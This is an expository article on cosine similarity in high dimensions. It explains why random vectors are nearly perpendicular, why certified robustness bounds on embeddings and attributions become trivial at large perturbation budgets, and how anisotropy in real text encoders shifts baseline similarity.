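# Cosine similarity in high dimensions: why unrelated vectors look perpendicular and why certified bounds become trivial for large perturbations

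## What is cosine similarity, and what does it mean to certify it?

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. Search engines have long used it to compare documents by their word counts, and machine-learning systems now use it to compare the vectors that neural networks compute from images and sentences. A small, deliberate change to an input can make its vector point in a different direction. Some researchers have therefore proved that the similarity between the vectors before and after the change cannot fall below a stated value. This value gets lower as the permitted change grows. Once it is close to the similarity between two unrelated vectors, the proof does little to show that the original and changed vectors are still related.

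### The measure and its link to distance

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, its coordinates, and its dimension d is how many of them there are. The length of a vector a, written ‖a‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The dot product a · b of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths:

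cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The vectors a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) have dot product 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and each has length 5. Their cosine similarity is therefore 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, the cosine of an angle of about 16°. Replacing b with (40, 30) multiplies both the dot product and the length of b by ten, so the similarity stays 0.96. If b is instead (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the vectors are perpendicular.

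Since length drops out, one may as well shrink or stretch both vectors to length 1 first. Their cosine similarity is then simply their dot product. For two such unit vectors u and v, multiplying out the squared distance gives

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 u · v = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

In the example, the unit vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). They differ by 0.2 in each coordinate, so the squared distance is 0.08, which equals 2 − 2 × 0.96. Because of this identity, the cosine similarity of two unit vectors determines the distance between them, and vice versa.

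| Cosine similarity | Angle | Distance between unit vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0 |
| 0.96 | 16° | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 1 |
| 0 | 90° | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| −1 | 180° | 2 |

### Embeddings and attributions

An embedding is the vector a model produces to represent an input such as an image or a sentence, usually with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. In a typical retrieval task, the system computes one embedding for a photograph and one for each of many captions, then returns the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's. Doubling the length of the photograph's embedding would double its dot product with every caption's embedding without changing the captions' order, so only its direction affects the answer. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) scales every embedding to length 1 before proving anything about it.

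People usually take a cosine similarity near 1 to mean similar content and one near 0 to mean different content. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), which uses embeddings in grading students' answers, accepts this reading only if the model's training took cosine similarity into account. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) derived the exact embeddings of some simple linear models and found that cosine similarity can be arbitrary, depending on how the training penalised large parameters. A proof that two embeddings stay close in direction therefore does not by itself show that they stay close in meaning.

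The other kind of vector is the attribution, which scores how much each input feature, such as a pixel, contributed to a prediction. One common method, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from a reference image (often a black one) to the real image. It averages how sensitive the model's score is to each pixel value along the line, then multiplies that average by the total change in the pixel value. These attribution scores add up to the difference between the model's scores for the two images. An attribution has one coordinate per input feature, so for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, with three values per pixel, it has 150,528 dimensions.

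People who consult an attribution mostly want to know how the features rank in importance. Suppose the original attribution gives two features the scores (6, 4), and an attacker can shift it to (8, 6) or to (4, 6). Both shifts move it the same distance, about 2.83, but only the second reverses the order of the features. Cosine similarity to the original separates the two cases, at 0.998 for the first and 0.923 for the second. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, show the same effect on real images. They also prove that a higher cosine similarity goes with a higher expected rank correlation, a standard score for how far two lists agree on order. Their theorem is about averages, so individual pairs of attributions can be exceptions, and it assumes, among other things, that no score is negative. An attribution's length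 has no bearing on which feature comes first, but it does carry some information. If no score is negative and the reference image scores zero, the length of an integrated-gradients attribution cannot exceed the model's score for the class.

### The attack budget

The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes evasion attacks as changes to a model's inputs at the time of use that produce adversarial examples, which resemble the original inputs but lead the model to the output the attacker wants. An attack on an attribution instead distorts the explanation while leaving the prediction unchanged, so a doctor or an accident investigator would see the right answer with the wrong reasons.

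The problem is only meaningful if the change to the input is limited, because otherwise an attacker could swap the whole image for another one. The limit is the attack budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a norm, a rule that gives a vector a single magnitude. Most of the literature uses one of two norms. In the examples, pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255.

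- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length defined above. With an ℓ2 budget of 64/255, an attacker may change one pixel value by 64 steps, or all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image by about a sixth of a step each.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker may change every value in the image by up to 8 steps.

One has to know a budget's norm to know how large a change it allows. An ℓ∞ attacker who changes every pixel value in that image by the full 8 steps makes a change of ℓ2 length 12.2, nearly fifty times the ℓ2 budget in the first example. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports attacks under both budgets on a system that spots defects in photographs. The ℓ2 attacks did less damage, as the difference in size would suggest. The cosine guarantees of Xia and colleagues, and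 those for attributions, use ℓ2 budgets.

### Proof against test

A certified bound is a proven lower limit T on cosine similarity that holds for every input change within the budget. If x is the clean input, g(x) the vector the model computes from it, and δ the change, the claim is

cos(g(x), g(x + δ)) ≥ T for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A certified bound must hold for every allowed perturbation, whereas an attack shows only how far one search procedure lowered the similarity. A better procedure might lower it further, so the lowest similarity an attack finds is an upper bound on the true worst case, while a certified bound is a lower bound. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defended image classifiers, likewise notes that attacks give an upper bound on accuracy under the worst allowed change. NIST observes that many defences are supported only by tests, and that new attacks may defeat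 them.

The certified lower bound on similarity can be far below the lowest similarity that attacks find. Xia and colleagues certified embeddings from CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in a common space, after adding a component that makes it more stable under noise. Their method relies on randomized smoothing, which replaces the model's output with its average over randomly perturbed copies of the input. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and their larger noise setting, they could prove a similarity above 0.5 for 37.2% of test images. When they attacked the same system at the same budget, with full knowledge of how it worked, they reported that the similarity stayed above 0.5 in 100% of cases. Either the certified bound is very loose or the attacks were too weak to find the most damaging perturbations, and we can't tell which from these two percentages.

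The certified bound needed depends on how the vector is used. Suppose a photograph's embedding has similarity 0.30 with the right caption and 0.20 with the runner-up, and the two captions have similarity 0.50 with each other. The formula that Xia and colleagues derive for retrieval guarantees that the right caption stays ahead of the runner-up only if the certified bound exceeds √(1 − 0.1² / (2 × (1 − 0.5))) = √0.99, or about 0.995. That allows the embedding to turn by less than 6°. A bound of 0.5 meaningfully restricts the attacker but does not guarantee that the right caption stays ahead.

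Guarantees from random noise usually involve the normal distribution. The standard normal distribution is the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its cumulative function Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from it is at most z. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5 by symmetry, Φ(1) ≈ 0.841, Φ(2) ≈ 0.977, and Φ(−1) ≈ 0.159. The inverse function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back to the corresponding z, so Φ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.674.

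Φ ranges from 0 to 1 and cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, so 2Φ(z) − 1 rescales Φ to the range of cosine similarity. It equals 0.5 at z ≈ 0.674 and 0 at z = 0, and it approaches −1 as z becomes very negative. In a certificate of this form, a larger budget means a smaller z.

### When a bound is trivial

A certified lower bound on cosine similarity can be trivial in two senses. In the strict sense, the bound is −1, which excludes nothing because no pair of vectors can have a lower cosine similarity. In the weaker sense, the bound is at or below the baseline similarity, the average cosine similarity between vectors of unrelated inputs in the same model, and so excludes nothing of interest. If the baseline is 0 and the certified bound for a photograph of a dog is also 0, the attacked embedding could still be as far from the original as the embedding of an unrelated photograph, such as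 one of a lorry. The bound does rule out the half of all directions that are more than 90° from the original, but that would reassure few users of the system.

Zero is the usual baseline for unrelated vectors because randomly chosen directions have an average cosine similarity of zero, and in high dimensions nearly every random pair is close to that average. Real models can have other baselines. Vectors without negative coordinates, such as word counts, never have a similarity below zero, and *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) warns that the geometry of some text encoders makes cosine similarity unreliable. If a model's baseline is 0.3, a certified bound of 0.2 is trivial in the second sense, even though it is above zero.

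Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, average the attribution over random points in a ball around the input and prove a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the averages before and after an attack. For a standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and a ball of radius 3.5, the bound falls from 0.30 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to 0.20 at a budget of 2. They add that as the budget grows without limit, the similarity "will tend to 0 in high dimensional space", which makes the bound trivial.

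That explanation relies on how unrelated vectors behave, but an attacked vector isn't random. The attacker chose the change, and the same model computed both vectors from inputs that may still have much in common. If the proof is loose, the certified lower bound can also fall to zero while the true similarity stays high. Why, then, does the guarantee fall to the level of unrelated vectors as the perturbation budget grows, and how much of that fall comes from the geometry, the proof method and the model?

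## Why are two random directions in high dimension almost perpendicular?

To tell whether a guaranteed cosine similarity is any higher than that of unrelated vectors, we need to know how similar unrelated vectors usually are. The simplest model of unrelated vectors is two directions chosen independently at random, with every direction equally likely. The distribution of their cosine similarity depends only on the dimension d.

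### One coordinate of a random unit vector

We can pick a random direction in d dimensions by drawing d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution and dividing the resulting vector by its length. The joint probability density of the d numbers depends only on the length of the vector they form, so all directions are equally likely.

Let u and v be two unit vectors from this procedure. Their cosine similarity is u · v. Rotating both vectors together leaves the angle between them unchanged, so one may rotate them until u = (1, 0, …, 0). Since v had no preferred direction before the rotation, it has none afterwards. The dot product is now simply v₁, the first coordinate of v, and the question about angles has become a question about the size of one coordinate of a random unit vector. The coordinates of v satisfy

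v₁² + v₂² + … + v_d² = 1

By symmetry, all d squared coordinates have the same average. These averages add up to 1, so each is 1/d. The distribution of v₁ is symmetric about 0, so its mean is 0 and its variance equals its average square, 1/d. The cosine similarity of two random directions therefore has mean 0, variance 1/d and standard deviation 1/√d.

The dot product before the rotation gives the same estimate. It is a sum of d products, each with a typical size of about 1/d and a random sign. Because the signs are random, the products mostly cancel, and the sum has a typical size of about √d times that of a single product, which is √d × 1/d = 1/√d.

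| Dimension d | A vector of this dimension | Standard deviation of the cosine | Standard deviation of the angle | Chance of a cosine beyond ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a direction in ordinary space | 0.577 | 39° | 90% |
| 100 | a small word embedding (output) | 0.100 | 5.7° | 32% |
| 768 | a common size of text embedding (output) | 0.036 | 2.1° | 0.6% |
| 3,072 | a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels (input) | 0.018 | 1.0° | 3 in 100 million |
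| 150,528 | a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels (input), or its attribution | 0.0026 | 0.15° | below 1 in 10³⁰⁰ |

For d = 768, a cosine of 0.1 is 2.77 standard deviations from the mean, and a normal variable falls at least that far from its mean, in either direction, about 0.6% of the time. The exact distribution of the cosine justifies using the normal distribution here.

### Area gathers at the equator

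Take u as the north pole of the unit sphere. The cosine similarity between u and v is then the height t of v above the equator, and the probability of each value is the share of the sphere's area at that height. Andrews (2010), in *High-Dimensional Measures and Geometry*, finds such areas by slicing the sphere with parallel planes. The slice at height t is a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − t²). In ordinary space it is a circle of latitude, and its length is proportional to its radius. In d dimensions its size is proportional to the radius raised to the power d − 2. The strip of surface between two nearby heights t and t + dt slants inwards, so its width along the surface is dt/√(1 − t²). Multiplying size by width gives a probability density proportional to

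(1 − t²)^((d−2)/2) × (1 − t²)^(−1/2) = (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2)

*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the same density with its constant, Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d − 1)/2)), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large d, the constant is close to √(d/(2π)).

In three dimensions the exponent is 0, so every cosine between −1 and 1 is equally likely. This is Archimedes' result that bands of equal height on a sphere have equal area. For d = 768 the exponent is 382.5, so the density at t = 0.1 is 0.99^382.5, or about 2%, of its value at t = 0, and the density at t = 0.5 is about 10⁻⁴⁸ times that value. Nearly all the area of a high-dimensional sphere therefore lies in a thin band around the equator. Any point can serve as the north pole, so the same is true of the equator perpendicular to any direction.

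For small t, (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2) is close to e^(−dt²/2), the shape of a normal density with variance 1/d. Cai and colleagues prove that when the angle's deviation from 90°, in radians, is multiplied by √(d − 2), its distribution approaches the standard normal as d grows. In their plots, the two distributions match closely from about d = 5.

A simple bound on the tails holds at every d:

P(|cos(u, v)| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−dt²/2)

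A geometric argument proves the bound for t up to 1/√2. The directions whose cosine with u is at least t form a cap on the unit sphere. Joining each point of the cap to the sphere's centre makes a solid cone with a rounded top, and the cone's share of the unit ball's volume equals the cap's share of the sphere's area. The cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − t²) centred at tu. The smaller ball has (1 − t²)^(d/2) times the volume of the unit ball, so the cap's share is at most (1 − t²)^(d/2), which is at most e^(−dt²/2) because 1 − t² ≤ e^(−t²). Including the matching cap around −u doubles the bound to 2e^(−dt²/2). For larger t, a slightly different small ball gives the same bound.

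The bound is somewhat loose. At d = 768 and t = 0.1 it gives 4.3%, about eight times the true probability. Cai and colleagues give a sharper version and deduce from it that, for any constant c above 1, the angle between two random vectors lies within √(c ln d / d) radians of 90° with probability tending to 1 as d grows. With c = 2 and d = 768, that margin is 7.5°.

Wang and Kong's bound for ImageNet attributions is 0.20. With 150,528 coordinates, that is about 78 standard deviations above zero, the mean for random directions, so the bound still excludes practically all of them. It can be close to trivial in the weaker sense only if unrelated attributions from a real network are much more alike than random directions are.

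### The closest of a million random vectors

The best match for a query in a large collection is an extreme value. Suppose the collection holds N random vectors. The expected number of them with a cosine of at least t to the query is N times the probability for one vector, which is at most N e^(−dt²/2). Setting this equal to 1 gives the level that the closest vector should roughly reach:

t ≈ √(2 ln N / d)

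For a million vectors at d = 768 (the output dimension of the embedding model), the formula gives 0.19. The tail bound slightly overstates the probabilities, and the exact density gives a cosine similarity closer to 0.17 for the closest vector. The formula's value rises very slowly with the size of the collection, and a billion vectors would raise it only to 0.23. It falls faster with dimension, to 0.014 for a million vectors at d = 150,528.

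A certified bound of 0.15 on the cosine similarity of 768-dimensional embeddings is about four standard deviations above the average for unrelated vectors, so it isn't trivial compared with that average. Yet in a random collection of a million vectors, about 15 would be at least that similar to the clean embedding. In a search over that collection, the attacked embedding could therefore satisfy the bound and still be no closer to the clean embedding than several irrelevant items are.

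Cai and colleagues study the closest pair among all n vectors, which form about n²/2 pairs. Replacing N with n²/2 gives a cosine of about √(4 ln n / d), where the logarithmic term is twice as large as for a single query compared with n vectors. Their exact result adds a correction. When ln n grows no faster than √d, d cos² for the closest pair fluctuates around a level that grows as 4 ln n − ln ln n. For a million vectors at d = 768, which form half a trillion pairs, their limiting distribution puts the cosine of the closest pair at about 0.25, an angle of about 76°.

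In low dimensions, random vectors can be much more similar by chance. Cai and colleagues give an example with 50 random vectors in 30 dimensions, where the cosine similarity between two of them can reach 0.615. The correlation coefficient of two lists of measurements is their cosine similarity after subtracting each list's mean, so the most similar pair also shows how strong a correlation can arise by chance.

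### How many nearly perpendicular directions fit

At most d directions in d-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular to each other. If one tolerates a small deviation t, far more can fit. Draw n random vectors. They form fewer than n²/2 pairs, and each pair has a cosine beyond ±t with probability at most 2e^(−dt²/2), so the chance that any pair at all breaks the tolerance is less than n² e^(−dt²/2). As long as

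n ≤ e^(dt²/4)

this is at most 1, so some draw of n vectors must keep every pair within the tolerance. The number of nearly perpendicular directions therefore grows exponentially with d.

The rate of this exponential growth depends heavily on the tolerance t. At d = 768 and t = 0.1, the formula guarantees only 6 vectors, even though 768 exactly perpendicular ones exist. A tolerance of 0.2 gives about 2,000, and 0.3 gives about 32 million. At d = 150,528, a tolerance of 0.1 is enough for more than 10¹⁶⁰.

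The theorems of Cai and colleagues show what happens to random vectors as the collection grows along with the dimension:

- If ln n grows more slowly than d, all the pairwise angles converge to 90°, including the smallest and the largest.
- If ln n / d tends to a positive constant β, the cosine of the closest pair tends to √(1 − e^(−4β)), which lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- If ln n grows faster than d, the smallest angle tends to 0 and the largest to 180°.

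With β = 0.1, the closest pair has a cosine of about 0.57. At d = 768, reaching that β would require about 10³³ vectors, far more than any database holds. So in any real database of purely random vectors of that dimension, every pair would be nearly perpendicular.

### Lengths and distances

The same averaging keeps lengths and distances nearly constant. A quantity that depends on many independent coordinates tends to stay close to its average, which mathematicians call concentration. A Gaussian vector x has d coordinates drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, and here we do not divide it by its length. Its squared length is a sum of d independent squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). When a squared length near d changes by √(2d), the length changes by about √(2d)/(2√d) ≈ 0.71. The length of x is therefore close to √d,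 with a spread of about 0.71 at any large d.

The lecture notes *Gaussian Annulus Theorem* state that, for any β up to √d, the length of a d-dimensional standard Gaussian vector lies between √d − β and √d + β with probability at least 1 − 3e^(−cβ²), where c is a fixed positive constant. The exponent does not depend on d, so as d increases, the shell that holds nearly all the probability grows in radius but not in thickness. Hardly any points lie near the origin, even though the density is highest there, because that region has so little volume.

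For two independent Gaussian vectors x and y, each coordinate of x − y has variance 2. The distance between them is therefore √2 times the length of a standard Gaussian vector, so it is close to √(2d) with a spread of about 1. Pythagoras' theorem gives the same value, because x and y are nearly perpendicular and each has length about √d. At d = 768, the lengths are about 27.7 and the distances about 39.2, so the spread is 2.6% of the distance. At d = 150,528, the distances are about 548.7 and the spread is only 0.2% of that. As d grows, the differences between distances stay about the same size but become small relative to the distances.

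*Indexability, concentration, and VC theory* (2010) proves a similar result for nearest neighbours, using random points in a cube, in a ball or from a Gaussian distribution. As d grows, the distance from a query to its nearest neighbour approaches the typical distance between any two points, except for a set of queries whose probability shrinks exponentially with d. This convergence can be slow. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) reports a simulation with 10,000 random points in the 50-dimensional unit cube, where the median distance from a query to its nearest neighbour was 1.97, still 31% less than the mean distance between two points, 2.87.

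### When the nearest point is hardly nearer than the farthest

The best-known theorem on this subject dates from 1999, when Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, asked under what conditions the contrast between near and far points vanishes. They take n independent data points from one distribution and a query point that is independent of all of them. DMIN is the distance from the query to its nearest data point and DMAX the distance to the farthest, so the ratio DMAX/DMIN measures the contrast. Their condition concerns the relative variance of the distance D between the query and a random data point,

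variance of Dᵖ / (mean of Dᵖ)²

for some fixed positive power p. If the relative variance tends to 0 as the dimension grows, then for every ε > 0 (here just a small number, not an attack budget) the probability that DMAX ≤ (1 + ε) DMIN tends to 1.

A quantity with mean 1 and variance that tends to 0 converges to 1, so each Dᵖ divided by its mean converges to 1. If the number of points is fixed, the smallest and largest of these scaled distances also converge to 1, and so does their ratio. For Gaussian vectors with p = 2, the relative variance is 2/d, which tends to 0 as d grows.

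Independence between coordinates is sufficient for the condition but not necessary. Beyer and colleagues give an example in which every coordinate is correlated with every other and the theorem still applies. In another of their examples, the coordinates are independent but the i-th one has variance 1/i, so later coordinates matter less and less. The relative variance still tends to 0, but much more slowly. At d = 768 it is about 0.063, the same as for only 32 coordinates of equal variance, whereas 768 coordinates of equal variance would give 0.0026. Distances can therefore be much less concentrated than you would expect from the number of coordinates.

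The theorem gives a limit without a rate, so Beyer and colleagues used simulations to measure the ratio of the farthest point's distance to the nearest point's, averaging over 1,000 queries on a million random points. For points uniform in a cube, the ratio was about ten million in one dimension. It fell by six orders of magnitude by 10 dimensions, and to 4 by 20 dimensions. The example with correlations between all coordinates behaved almost identically. When the points lay on a two-dimensional plane inside the larger space, the ratio stayed about as high as for ordinary two-dimensional data, regardless of how many dimensions the larger space had.

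*On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) compares the mean distance, rather than the farthest distance, with the distance to the nearest neighbour. This ratio also tends to 1 as the relative variance goes to 0. It is arguably more useful for search, where the distance to the farthest point rarely matters.

The theorem assumes that the number of points stays fixed as the dimension grows and that the query is independent of the data. Beyer and colleagues note that for points at the corners of a cube, nearest-neighbour queries become meaningful again once the number of points approaches the number of corners, 2^d. This agrees with Cai and colleagues' result that the smallest angle between points moves away from 90° only when the number of points is exponentially large in the dimension. If the query is a slightly altered copy of a stored item, or falls inside a tight cluster, its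 nearest neighbour can be far closer than everything else. An attacked input is an altered copy of a clean one, so the theorem does not apply to the distance between them.

Nearly equal distances also do not imply perpendicular vectors. For two random points in the unit cube, the product of matching coordinates averages 1/4 and the square of a coordinate averages 1/3, so in high dimensions their cosine similarity concentrates near (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75. It is well above 0 because all the coordinates are positive. The points in the main simulation of Beyer and colleagues would thus be at nearly equal distances from each other, but about 41° apart as seen from the origin. Subtracting the cube's centre from every point would leave the distances the same and shift the cosines to around 0.

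In *When Is 'Nearest Neighbor' Meaningful* (2009), Durrant and Kabán proved the converse of the theorem, which is that if DMAX/DMIN tends to 1, the relative variance must tend to 0. They assume a sample large enough for the mean of Dᵖ to lie between the smallest and largest observed values. Distances therefore keep their contrast in any number of dimensions as long as the relative variance does not tend to 0.

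The paper analyses models in which a few hidden factors influence many coordinates, to show that this can happen in realistic data. In the simplest model, coordinate i of a data point is xᵢ = aᵢy + δᵢ, where y is one random number shared by the whole point, aᵢ is a constant and δᵢ is independent noise. Distance is the length of this vector, so the query is effectively at the origin. If y is uniform between 0 and 2, every aᵢ is 1 and there is no noise, the relative variance is 0.8 in any dimension. With noise of variance 1, it tends to 0.26 as the dimension grows. In the paper's simulations, with up to 1,000 dimensions, the estimates converged to the predicted limits.

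The contrast between distances survives noise only if the hidden factors contribute to a number of coordinates that grows in proportion to d. Adding coordinates that contain only noise eventually destroys the contrast. The number of hidden factors does not have to be limited. Durrant and Kabán construct cases with an unlimited number of factors in which correlations between coordinates keep distances from concentrating.

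Such factors also keep vectors from being nearly perpendicular. In the model with noise of variance 1, two data points that both have y = 1 have a dot product of about d and squared lengths of about 2d each, so their cosine similarity is about 0.5 however large d becomes. The result for random directions depends on having many independent coordinates. Whether the embeddings and attributions of real models have them is an empirical question.

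### Random directions and chosen ones

The results above about angles apply to randomly chosen vectors. The tail bound limits the share of directions that are far from perpendicular to u, but that share is not zero. At d = 150,528, fewer than one direction in 10³⁰⁰ has a cosine similarity with u beyond ±0.1, but u itself and −u are among them. Someone who can choose a direction can pick one of these deliberately, however rare they are.

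Suppose we add a change of length 2 to a vector u of length 1. A random change would be nearly perpendicular to u, so the sum would have a length of about √5 and a cosine similarity with u of about 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. As random changes get longer, the similarity falls towards 0, and only small fluctuations take it lower. The change −2u, chosen deliberately, also has length 2, but it turns u into −u and gives a similarity of −1.

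An attacker usually controls the model's input, not its output vector, but the input space has the same gap between random and chosen changes. A random change of length ε in an input space of 150,528 dimensions has a component of only about ε/√150,528, or ε/388, along any fixed direction. An attacker who knows that the model is sensitive to that direction can make a change of length ε entirely along it. A model may therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still be vulnerable to a much smaller deliberate change.

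The geometry of random vectors therefore gives no reason to expect a worst-case bound to level off at 0. Wang and Kong expect the similarity of attributions to tend to 0 at large perturbation budgets, which would follow from near-perpendicularity if the attribution of a distant input were like a fresh random draw. But an attacker who can steer the attribution could move it anywhere between perpendicular and opposite to the original, and only the model's properties can rule that out.

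## Do the vectors inside real models behave like random ones?

The cosine similarity of two random directions in d dimensions has mean 0 and variance 1/d because every direction is equally likely. The vectors inside a real model can depart from this in two ways. They may share an offset, so that they all lean the same way, which raises the average similarity of unrelated vectors. They may also vary much more along some directions than others, which widens the spread around that average.

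### Baseline and effective dimension

*On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology* (Smith, Ortmann and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for both effects. The intended application is experiments that treat cells with drugs and record the resulting changes as a vector. Similar vectors can suggest that two drugs work in the same way, but only if the vectors are more similar than those of unrelated drugs usually are.

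Suppose every vector is an independent draw from a distribution with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Rotating all the vectors together leaves their cosines unchanged, so we can choose axes along which the coordinates are uncorrelated. Call the variances along these axes λ₁, …, λ_d. Their sum is the trace of Σ, written tr Σ, and the sum of their squares is tr(Σ²).

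For two independent vectors a and b, the dot product averages ‖μ‖², and the squared length of each vector averages ‖μ‖² + tr Σ. If d is large and no single direction dominates, the lengths hardly vary, so the average squared length can stand in for the denominator of the cosine. This gives the baseline similarity:

baseline ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + tr Σ)

If the offset and the variation contribute equally to the squared length, the baseline is 0.5 in any dimension. For random points in the unit cube, the formula gives 0.75, the value found earlier.

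If the data are centred, meaning that μ = 0, the baseline is 0. Each product aᵢbᵢ then has variance λᵢ², so the variance of the cosine is

variance ≈ tr(Σ²) / (tr Σ)²

When all d variances are equal, tr(Σ²)/(tr Σ)² is 1/d. Its inverse, (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²), is therefore the number of equal-variance directions that would give the same spread of cosines. This number is the effective dimension, which many papers call the participation ratio.

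Suppose 16 of 768 coordinates have variance 400 and the other 752 have variance 1. Then tr Σ = 16 × 400 + 752 = 7,152, and tr(Σ²) = 16 × 160,000 + 752 = 2,560,752. The effective dimension is 7,152²/2,560,752, or about 20, so the cosine of two unrelated vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.22, compared with 0.036 for 768 coordinates of equal variance. About two-thirds of unrelated pairs have a cosine beyond ±0.1, compared with 0.6% in the equal-variance case, and about one pair in a hundred has a cosine above 0.5. In a collection of a million random vectors, the closest one to a query has a cosine of about 0.17 in 768 equal-variance dimensions and about 0.84 in 20.

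Smith and colleagues prove that, under their approximation, the variance of the cosine for centred data is smallest when all the λᵢ are equal. The effective dimension therefore never exceeds d. If the data have an offset, and the ratio of each coordinate's mean to its standard deviation is held fixed, the variance of the cosine is smallest when coordinates with a large ratio vary less than the others, by a factor of at most 2.

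The formulas assume that vector lengths are constant, so Smith and colleagues checked them by simulation in 100 to 1,000 dimensions. The predicted and observed variances had a correlation of 0.9995 for centred data and 0.989 for data with an offset. They also point out that a smaller variance usually makes related pairs easier to tell from unrelated ones, but adding coordinates of pure noise reduces the variance without helping to find related pairs.

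### Dropping the signs moves the baseline

Attribution scores can be negative, and people often compare their absolute values to see how much each pixel mattered, whether it raised or lowered the prediction. Taking absolute values creates an offset that the signed scores did not have. The table applies the baseline formula to vectors whose coordinates are independent draws z from the standard normal distribution.

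| What one compares | Mean of a coordinate | Mean square | Baseline similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| z, with its sign | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the absolute value of z | √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 | 1 | 2/π ≈ 0.64 |
| the positive part of z (negative values set to 0) | 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40 | 1/2 | 1/π ≈ 0.32 |

At d = 150,528, the dimension of an attribution for a 224 × 224 colour image, nearly every pair of random vectors falls within 0.01 of these values. The absolute values of two pure-noise attributions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.64. A reported similarity of 0.6 may therefore mean that the attributions are unrelated, and a certified bound of 0.2 or 0.3 on unsigned attributions would be trivial in the weaker sense.

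Real attributions could have a higher baseline than this. For instance, if most photographs show their subject in the middle, even unrelated attributions would tend to have their large scores there.

### Narrow cones in language models

In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh measured the vectors inside BERT and GPT-2, two early language models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* recounts that the vectors lay in a narrow cone, so even two random sentences looked similar. Researchers call this uneven use of the space anisotropy.

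*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) still follows Ethayarajh in measuring it, using two numbers for each layer of a model. The first is the mean cosine similarity of 10,000 random pairs, which directly estimates the baseline. The second is the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. If all the vectors have the same length, the square of this ratio is the baseline, because the average dot product over all pairs equals the squared length of the average vector.

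Later work disputed how to interpret the cone. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) argued that a few "rogue" coordinates with very large values dominate the cosine and hide the information in the others. Xingyu Cai and colleagues (2021) found that the vectors form clusters and are spread more evenly within a cluster than overall. Gao and colleagues (2021) showed that the vectors spread out under contrastive training, which rewards a model for giving matching texts similar vectors and other texts different ones.

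The transformer architecture, which nearly all current language models use, does not by itself force the final embeddings into a narrow cone. In 2026, V. S. Raghu Parupudi's *Anisotropy Decides* measured 19 text encoders, all of them transformers, and found baselines from 0.016 to 0.996. Ordinary language-model training may still favour a narrow cone, and contrastive training doesn't reliably remove it. For example, the language model Mistral-7B has a baseline of 0.47, and E5-Mistral-7B, an embedding model made from it by contrastive training, has 0.41.

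### Measurements on embedding models

Parupudi reports the effective dimension as a share of the number of coordinates. Multiplying by that number gives the last column of the table.

| Encoder | Coordinates | Baseline similarity | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.996 | about 2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 768 | 0.954 | about 23 |
| BERT-base | 768 | 0.549 | about 50 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.406 | about 33 |
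| E5-large | 1,024 | 0.696 | about 122 |
| BGE-large | 1,024 | 0.308 | about 128 |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 384 | 0.018 | about 142 |
| all-mpnet-base | 768 | 0.016 | about 170 |

RoBERTa-base is close to the worked example, with 768 coordinates and an effective dimension of 23. The number of coordinates predicts the effective dimension poorly. E5-Mistral-7B has more than ten times as many coordinates as all-MiniLM-L6, but its effective dimension is about a quarter as large.

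An encoder with a high baseline can still have a high effective dimension. E5-large has a high baseline, but its vectors vary in many directions around their shared offset. Parupudi compared cosine similarity with 18 other measures on tasks such as judging how similar two sentences are. On E5-large and the nine other well-spread encoders, none did noticeably better than cosine similarity. An offset can raise all the scores without changing the ranking of pairs.

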